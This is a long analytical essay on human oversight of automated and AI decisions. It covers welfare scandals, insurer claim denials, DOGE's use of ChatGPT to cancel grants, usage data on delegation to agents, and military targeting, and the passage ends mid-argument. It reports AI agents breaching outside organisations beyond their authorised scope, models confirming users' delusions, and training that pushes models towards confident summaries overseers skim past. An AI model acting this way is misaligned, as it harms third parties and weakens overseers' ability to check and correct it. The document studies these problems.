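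People also approve a machine's output when no employer requires them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with the chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really hers, or acting against her own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, if a user handed over many decisions in different parts of her life, they recorded a severe potential for acting against her own values.

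Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or actions were rarer, though each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates varied widely by subject. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, they found potential disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

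Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user returning to express regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, roughly one in 5,600. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and later said things like "it wasn't me". These users resemble an officer who signs a letter without thinking about it, except that they had asked for the letter. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but they could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher.

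A Claude model sorted the conversations into these categories. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a person's on a four-step scale, which is a fairly loose standard when the steps run from none to severe. The figures also come from private conversations, so they don't measure how often an officer accepts a score instead of using her own judgement.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others, which suggests that people may not object when it happens. If officers are like these users, an agency can't find out whether its reviews are working by asking officers whether they like the software. Sharma and colleagues don't treat all deference as harmful, though. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice hasn't lost anything, and an officer who defers to a score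 on a point where she knows it is better than her own judgement may be judging well.

### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues draw the strong conclusion from such research that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that companies assign people to supervise agents, then build the agents in a way that wears down the abilities supervision requires. An overseer has to follow a plan with many steps, remember what the agent has done and foresee what could go wrong, while also doing her own work. Most agents give her little help beyond a request for approval.

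Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on people's reactions and count an approval as a success. A tired overseer approves whatever is quick to read and confidently written. If her approvals go back into training, the next model will write summaries that are even more confident and easier to skim, which will make her even less likely to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk that follows from how developers train models, even if nobody intends it, and they don't show that it has already happened to any particular agent.

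Their paper answers three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and temporary, and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while it is still working. They also cite a growing number of people who say they can't concentrate on the job, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. And they think agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but the evidence of harm is thin. Writing an essay with a chatbot is different from supervising one, and the Norwegian doctors showed no measurable loss of skill.

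Another objection is that better tools, such as explanations of each recommendation or fuller records, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. But an explanation only helps someone who reads it critically, and it can also pull the reader's judgement towards the recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation at Ruth's agency might read "six weekly hours: minus 18 points". That is accurate and useful to Ruth when she appeals, but an officer in a hurry could take it as proof that the software had considered her work properly. Better tools also can't help an officer who has sixty files to clear by five o'clock.

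The remaining objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, that systems serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them, and that training on human approval can't fix the problem if the people approving have stopped paying attention. The objection is stronger than they allow, because a person who checks nearly perfect software can easily do more harm than good. But an agency would first need to know that its software was nearly perfect, and it can't learn this from officers who approve everything, since they would approve a very bad system's recommendations as readily as a very good one's. Agencies can have models check other models, but somebody still has to find out whether the checking model is right.

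The evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. Most of the research behind it concerns people who use AI to do a task, and we can only infer that people who just supervise AI decline in the same way. The more modest claim, that a person's presence doesn't guarantee a real check, has much better support. It is also reason enough to doubt laws and company policies that require a human in the loop regardless of what that person can do.

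### Designing a review that involves judgement

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. Ruth's officer would read the file, enter "pay" or "refuse" with a sentence of reasons, and only then see the 41. If her decision differed from the recommendation, she would have to work out why. The agency would also have a record of its officers' independent judgements, which it could compare with tribunal decisions.

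Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which people chose ingredients to make meals healthier with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who were simply given explanations, but they still sometimes followed it. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced this error. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty, which gives companies that sell software to benefits offices a reason to leave out the steps that officers find annoying.

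An agency can also add friction by asking officers a question when they go to approve a recommendation, such as what evidence would change their minds. For Ruth's claim, the agency could ask the officer whether anyone helps her do the work she reported. This question would probably catch her case, but somebody would first have to know that the formula misses help at work. A general question would cover cases that nobody foresaw, but officers would soon learn to type the same answer every time. Friction therefore has to be rare to work, so an agency could let software handle the steps that don't need a person and interrupt the officer only for those that do.

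To counter fatigue and fading skill, Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. For example, an officer might decide every claim without the score on Fridays. They base these suggestions on earlier research into fatigue and automation, and have not tested them on people who supervise agents. The Norwegian trial gives rotation slight support, because its doctors did about as well as before when they went back to working unaided. But Pedersen and colleagues did not set out to test rotation, and had no comparison group that kept working with assistance.

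The laboratory evidence is therefore strongest for having reviewers decide before they see the machine's recommendation and for rewards with quick feedback, but it comes from experiments with meals and puzzles. It doesn't show whether officers would still respond to these measures after a year, or while a manager counted the files they closed. Institutions have often given reviewers much less time than participants had in any experiment.

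An agency could test its officers by planting known errors among the recommendations, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way, with fake weapons. If Ruth's agency slipped in 50 files with deliberate mistakes each month and its officers caught 15, its catch rate would be 30%. Senior officers could then decide a sample of the overturned recommendations again, to estimate how many had been right. The formula requires only those two rates and an estimate of how often the software errs. The agency could also track how long officers spend on each file, but officers who knew about it could leave a file open without working on it.

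Deciding first changes the error rate, but it also makes the officer judge Ruth's claim, because she has to reach her own view before she sees the score. The software then becomes a check on her instead of the other way round. She could still get the claim wrong. She would also spend as long on each file as she did before the agency bought the software, so an agency that bought it to save time has little reason to work this way unless someone requires it to.

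## What happened where institutions handed decisions to software

Most of what outsiders know about automated decisions in practice comes from lawsuits, official inquiries and investigative journalism. These usually focus on failures, so the famous cases show how things go wrong but not how often. In each case, it matters what the software produced, who could overrule it, what happened to the people affected, and who was held accountable.

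### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The Department of Human Services had designed the scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11. It relied heavily on a calculation called income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's banking regulator.

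Australian benefits depend on what someone earns in each fortnight, but the department could get only annual earnings from the tax office. Its software compared the annual figure with the earnings the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain. If he didn't reply or couldn't find his old payslips, the software spread his annual earnings evenly over the year.

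Suppose Dan, an invented worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, which comes to A$26,000. He then loses his job, claims a benefit from January to June and truthfully reports that he is earning nothing. The tax year runs from July to June, so the software calculates:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight

Dan now appears to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight he was on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (a simplified rule), the department appears to have overpaid him by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to an apparent debt of A$5,525, although Dan owes nothing.

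Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. But Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the robodebt Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The method therefore worked worst for the sort of people who claim benefits for part of a year.

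Officials had compared these records before Robodebt. According to extracts from the Commission's report, reprinted by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, they had already reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each year, and those files had probably yielded most of the overpayments. Robodebt targeted far more people and sent debt notices without human oversight, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes. That left Dan best placed to spot the mistake, and he had to prove it with payslips from a job he had left years earlier.

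People in the department also made a mistake that did not come from the software. Before it could charge a penalty, the department had to establish that a person had failed to report a change in income. Its internal legal advisers seem to have assumed this was true of anyone with an averaged debt. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption" in its report.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. In 2017 the benefits agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

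Some people got a proper review. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal might have led to a ruling that bound the department in every case, but the department didn't appeal and went on averaging other people's incomes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government waited until November 2019 to announce that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone, and that in 2020 it decided to reduce the existing ones to zero.

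The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations in its July 2023 report. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). She also referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption commission.

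In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015, during the preparation of a cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The Commission drew on evidence from more than 40 witnesses. It ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges.

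It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, departmental shortcomings explained why he hadn't realised that his advice was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the findings and said they supported his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice.

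If officials were already using income averaging before Robodebt, then the scheme applied an old shortcut on an enormous scale and removed the officials who might have asked for a payslip first. That makes it hard to blame the software, which did a division anyone could do on paper, but also hard to say that removing the officials changed nothing important.

The victims' class action ended in a A$1.8 billion settlement. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that this figure reflected the size of the scheme more than the redress people got. Most of it was debts the government cancelled and money it gave back. In 2025 the government agreed to another A$475 million in compensation.

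### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The law and the officials who applied it caused most of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A discriminatory algorithm also contributed, and people often blame the scandal on it.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare and checks later whether they qualified. Parents must pay part of the fees themselves. For years, the authority took the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share had to return the entire benefit. For example, if the benefit covered €10,000 of a mother's €12,000 fees and she paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, the authority would demand the whole €10,000 back.

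Officials also cut off families in groups. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong.

From 2013 a risk model scored applications for Dutch childcare benefits, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The officials weren't told why a score was high, so they had a reason to suspect a parent but no particular fact to check.

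The model helped determine which parents officials investigated, while the law determined how much an investigation could cost them. Under a milder law, the mother would still have been unfairly inspected, but she would have owed only a few hundred euros. Under the actual law, officials could have ruined her even if they had selected her at random, without the model. Discrimination in the selection was still a serious wrong, because it exposed families without Dutch nationality to that danger more often than others.

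This case counts against the expectation that human judgement will protect people from rules. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it adopted a different one. Its judges had the files, plenty of time and the authority to do so sooner.

A parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the government, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, though Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

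### Health insurers

Some American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that Cigna, a large insurer, used software to check each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which the company would cover it. The software sent mismatches to Cigna's doctors, who could sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

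Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors could have overruled the software, but 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to tell whether they should. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine claims, and that nobody went without care because it took place after treatment. Patients could still be billed for that treatment if their claim was refused.

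The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Ross and Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the estimate. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that margin is less than five hours. UnitedHealth says the tool guides staff and families and doesn't make coverage decisions.

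Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, out of every 10,000 patients refused, 20 would appeal and at least 18 would win. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 90%. But the lack of appeals from the other 9,980 isn't evidence that their refusals were right, since many of them were old and ill, and some will have died or paid for their own care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let them pursue the claim that UnitedHealth had broken a contractual promise that clinical staff would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

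Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, planned a pilot for 2026 called WISeR, in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments in six states before Medicare agrees to pay. Only a qualified clinician may refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to want refusals. Cigna's doctors were qualified clinicians too, so the rule will protect patients only if someone also checks how long the clinicians spend on each request and how often they disagree with the software.

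### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In the spring of 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties, used ChatGPT to help cancel research grants. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, and neither had worked in government or administered a grant before. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, had awarded the grants after review by outside experts, its own staff and an advisory council. McMahon, a federal judge in New York, described what the two men did in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing on their emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

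The agency's staff had already rated each grant by how closely it related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. For each grant the staff had marked "not applicable", Fox gave ChatGPT the short description and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He asked for an answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He didn't define DEI for ChatGPT, and he testified that he didn't know how it interpreted the term.

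ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, an edition of ancient Roman laws, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts. McMahon suspected that it had picked up from Fox's repeated requests what he was looking for. That is possible, but the wording of Fox's question explains much of this by itself. Most work in the humanities relates at least slightly to somebody's culture, and an answer that had to begin with yes or no could not begin by saying that the connection was slight.

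Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, had the legal power to award grants, so he should have been able to stop the cancellations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that grants should continue where the stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The officer at Ruth's agency signs her own letters, but the cancellation letters went out with McDonald's name typed by DOGE staff. He testified that he had not known ChatGPT wrote the reasons.

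Fox and Cavanaugh could have overruled ChatGPT. Cavanaugh testified that they read the short descriptions of the grants but never the applications. But the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer.

ChatGPT's effect on the choice of grants is harder to determine. The final lists combined its answers with the staff's ratings and covered about 1,477 grants, while only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". Since people who mean to cancel nearly everything need little help choosing, ChatGPT seems to have been more useful for writing a reason to put beside each grant, which it did faster than any reader could. None of the theories about automated decisions pays much attention to the use of software to justify decisions that people have more or less already made.

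People who lost grants had made plans around them. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor writing a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, said the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her job. DOGE cancelled her $60,000 grant four weeks before it was due to start. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship that depended on the agency's money.

WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the government defended the cuts in court as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification of grants by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and, as quoted in KSL's *Judge rules humanities grant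 terminations by DOGE were unlawful, discriminatory*, that the government couldn't escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT".

McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but didn't require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. It wasn't clear that day whether the government would appeal.

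The judgment strongly supports the tool view, but the outcome would have been the same if Fox had sorted the grants by hand, because the objection was to his criterion and his lack of authority. The scholars had also argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary. That argument is much closer to the displacement view, but McMahon declined to take up the claims under the statute on which it rested. The case therefore establishes that officials are responsible for what they do with a chatbot, but leaves open whether they had to consider each grant individually.

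The scholars also had to sue to learn how DOGE had chosen their grants. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI, and produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to. The letters had told grantees only that their work no longer met the agency's "needs and priorities", a reason too general for them to contest.

DOGE also used a language model on contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. In *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025), Roberts, Coleman and Umansky of ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program to label contracts the department could do without. The model was given only the first few pages of each contract and sometimes got the value badly wrong, putting contracts worth a few tens of thousands of dollars at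 $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". Lavingia told the reporters that nobody should just do what his code recommended, and the department said its staff had reviewed the list before cancelling anything. ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen cancellations from the list. If the staff rejected most of the recommendations, this was decision support working roughly as it should, with a poor tool, but the public evidence isn't good enough to tell whether they did.

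### Who chose the systems and who judged the cases

People remained in control of all these systems. Ministers and officials chose income averaging and kept it after a tribunal member had ruled against it. Cigna's managers decided that a batch of refusals needed only a signature, and Fox wrote the question he put to ChatGPT. When anyone was held responsible, it was a person or an institution, and no court or inquiry accepted that a machine was to blame. This supports the tool view as a description.

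Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less reassuring here. They count on pressure to avoid mistakes, but Robodebt's mistakes brought in money, so there was little such pressure. In these cases, the software gave the people in control more or less what they wanted, and those harmed by its mistakes had no control over it.

The displacement view is right that hardly anyone judged the individual cases. Nobody asked Dan when he had earned his A$26,000, and nobody at DOGE opened Kadetsky's application. Yet involving a person didn't reliably help. Dutch judges had the files and upheld the demands, and Cigna's doctors could have refused to sign. Reviewers often defer for psychological reasons, but many of these people also worked for an institution that had made clear which answer it wanted.

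An Australian case is the strongest argument for giving judgement back to front-line staff. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, warned in its report *Computer Says No* about the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government uses to set how much home care an older person gets. The tool regularly underestimates what people need, and assessors aren't allowed to correct it, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, an account of the report by the Vietnamese news agency Tin Tức TTXVN. An assessor who is sure that a man can't wash himself may still have to record a result that assumes he can.

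The procedure view's case against overrides applies when the formula is right on average. If the formula consistently errs in one direction, forbidding corrections leaves everyone with the error. The government could let assessors raise an award but not lower it, or count their objections and adjust the formula when there are many.

People outside the institution who could demand reasons and had no stake in the answer helped most in these cases. Carney cancelled debts for the few people who reached him, and McMahon got hold of the spreadsheets. This fits the narrower form of the argument from dignity, which holds that an agency owes Ruth reasons and a realistic appeal. But that protection can be slow. The grantees waited 13 months for their ruling, and many Australians had paid back money they never owed before the government gave up.

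### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

A supporter of the procedure view can fairly object that nobody had properly tested these systems. Averaging was never validated as a way to find debts, and Fox didn't check ChatGPT's answers against anything. But Amsterdam tested its system and then abandoned it.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications that should be investigated for mistakes or possible fraud. The model used 15 characteristics, such as whether the applicant had claimed before, and left out nationality and gender. A high score led a caseworker to investigate the application but did not by itself lead to a refusal.

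In tests on past cases, an early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch people more often than Dutch people. The developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data until the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city ended the project that November.

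The test on past cases had looked reassuring. The city found the problem only because it also ran a limited trial, compared the results with those of caseworkers, and counted wrongful suspicions separately for different groups. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the model from the start. Its members didn't want the city to treat applicants as suspects at all, however accurate the model was. The trial couldn't resolve that objection, and the city's caseworkers went on choosing whom to investigate.

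Stopping was also easier for the city because Smart Check was a pilot and no politician had yet promised savings from it. Robodebt went to the Australian cabinet as a budget measure, so the government was counting on the money before it sent the first letter.

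## How much is delegated to language models and agents today

The best evidence on how much people direct language models comes from the companies that sell them. It mostly covers people who use the models to chat or write software, not officials who decide claims like Ruth's. But it gives some idea of how much work people delegate to the models when they are free to choose, and how closely they monitor that work.

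### Automation and augmentation

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of Anthropic's regular Economic Index report on how people use Claude, sorts a sample of a million conversations into five types. Anthropic counts two of them as automation because the user contributes little. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user also asks for changes, such as making an email more casual. Anthropic counts the other three types as augmentation. In these, people develop a piece of work with Claude, have it check something they did, or learn from it.

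Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, up from 52% three months earlier, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Businesses that build Claude into their own software have delegated more. Anthropic classed 77% of their use as automation in September 2025. That share had dropped sharply by February, though PPC Land attributes the drop to a shift in classification.

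These categories don't reliably show whether people have given up their judgement. An officer at Ruth's agency who has Claude translate a doctor's letter has automated a task without giving up any judgement about the claim. Anthropic would probably count it as augmentation if another officer discussed the claim with Claude for twenty minutes, asked it to check her reasoning, and then adopted whatever it recommended.

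OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes asking, where the user wants information or advice, from doing, where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something. In mid-2025, 49% of messages were asking and 40% were doing, but doing made up 56% of messages about work. Asking can still affect decisions more than doing, since an officer's judgement is affected more by advice on whether to refuse a claim than by having the letter typed.

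In the June edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) rated how much discretion Claude had, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code, an agent that writes software, scored 0.37 points higher on average than Anthropic's chat and office products. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people were making. The rest came from people delegating more when making the same kind of thing. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude in the chat products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. How much people decide for themselves therefore seems to depend partly on which product they use.

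Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular users. Asked which of their tasks AI would never be able to do, they most often mentioned work that needs judgement and awareness of context. Yet more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year, perhaps because they think judgement takes up only a small part of their working time.

### Who decides when an agent does the work

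Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average.

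People who knew their subject delegated more. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. People with at least intermediate knowledge also reached a verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. This is good evidence for the tool view, because it suggests that people who understand what they want can direct a large amount of work without doing it themselves. But counting decisions gives each one the same weight. In Ruth's case, whether to allow for her sister's help would probably count as one execution decision among dozens.

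Agents usually work for short periods before they stop. The median turn in Claude Code lasted 45 seconds, according to a February 2026 Anthropic study reported by jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. They then became somewhat shorter, which Anthropic suggests was because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

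Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users were more willing to let Claude Code proceed without their approval at each step, but also interrupted it more often. According to jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rose from 20% to over 40% with experience, and interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. These users had moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent as it worked.

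Data from outside the laboratories also show people objecting to what agents do. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. They pushed back about as often when they relied on the agent to write all the code (vibe coding). But vibe coding introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code themselves. Users could see when the agent had built the wrong thing, but they couldn't spot security weaknesses just by trying out the program.

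*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that programmers intervene mainly when an agent departs from what they meant or does more than they asked. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined software changes that agents proposed, and found that when developers intervened, they typically did so twice. Projects were more likely to accept proposals in which a person had intervened. The interventions may have helped, or developers may have corrected only proposals that were already nearly good enough.

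A programmer knows what she asked an agent for, so she can check the result more easily than an officer who asks for the right decision on Ruth's claim without knowing the answer beforehand.

### More work than people can read

Anthropic has also studied its own staff, who may use agents more heavily than anyone else. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* in Financial Express.

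Even Anthropic employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they have built tools to keep track of the agents. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to respond. People at Anthropic still direct the work, but waiting for them slows it down, which gives the company a strong reason to make its agents ask less often.

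In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic says none of the work it measured is fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is better evidence of a rapid increase than of its exact size.

### What the figures leave out

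Anthropic sells AI, so it has reasons to publish some findings rather than others. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary to users and investors. It also has an interest in showing that people remain in charge, because customers and regulators want to hear that. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, since the conversations are private and Anthropic's own models do most of the classifying.

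More fundamentally, Anthropic can't see what happens after Claude replies. Suppose Ruth's agency sends her file to Claude and receives a draft refusal. Anthropic's records would look the same whether an officer then spent an hour on the file or the agency sent the letter unread. More usage data wouldn't show whether anyone reviewed the draft, which is what matters most in decisions about people.

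Surveys of firms are not affected by the company's interest in the results, but their measures are cruder. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Larger firms have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations take a long time to benefit from a new method.

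McCrory (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, writes in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that there is no job in which AI systematically handles every task. This is somewhat reassuring for benefits officers but less so for Ruth, since an agency could keep all its officers and still leave the decisions to software.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, agents from more than one laboratory acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI traced the attack to them only after Hugging Face had made it public. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted similar breaches and blamed badly configured tests. Both companies paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved a planned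 release because the model hadn't reliably kept within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These incidents are evidence against the tool view's claim that whoever sets an agent's task also controls how the agent carries it out. The companies could still stop their agents, which supports the tool view, but only if someone noticed the problem. The agents weren't deciding anyone's benefits or sentence, so the incidents are little evidence of whether people still judge individual cases.

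### Choosing targets in war

Military targeting is the hardest case for the view that people should keep making the judgements. The narrower argument from dignity is that Ruth should get reasons and a realistic appeal. Someone killed in an air strike gets neither, so any protection that human judgement offers has to come before the strike.

Governments have promised human judgement in general terms. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A draft text under negotiation at the United Nations calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Neither phrase specifies who must judge what, or when.

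Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that language-model agents could make human judgement ineffectual even if a person approves every strike. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. She is concerned about the early steps, in which analysts combine drone footage, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture.

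She gives the example of a commander who thinks a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks an agent to work out which. The agent might find that three cameras picked up a blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and name the most likely truck. To do this, it has to decide which sensors to trust, whether to look again with another one, and when it has enough evidence. It may also have to decide whether to consult a person, and even if programmers write a rule for this, the model has to interpret it. The agent also breaks the commander's order into smaller goals, which it can revise, and draws on its memory of earlier operations. It could therefore reach different conclusions in two situations that look the same to an officer.

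Davidovic's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Human judgement does its job only if it forms part of the explanation of why this target was hit instead of another.
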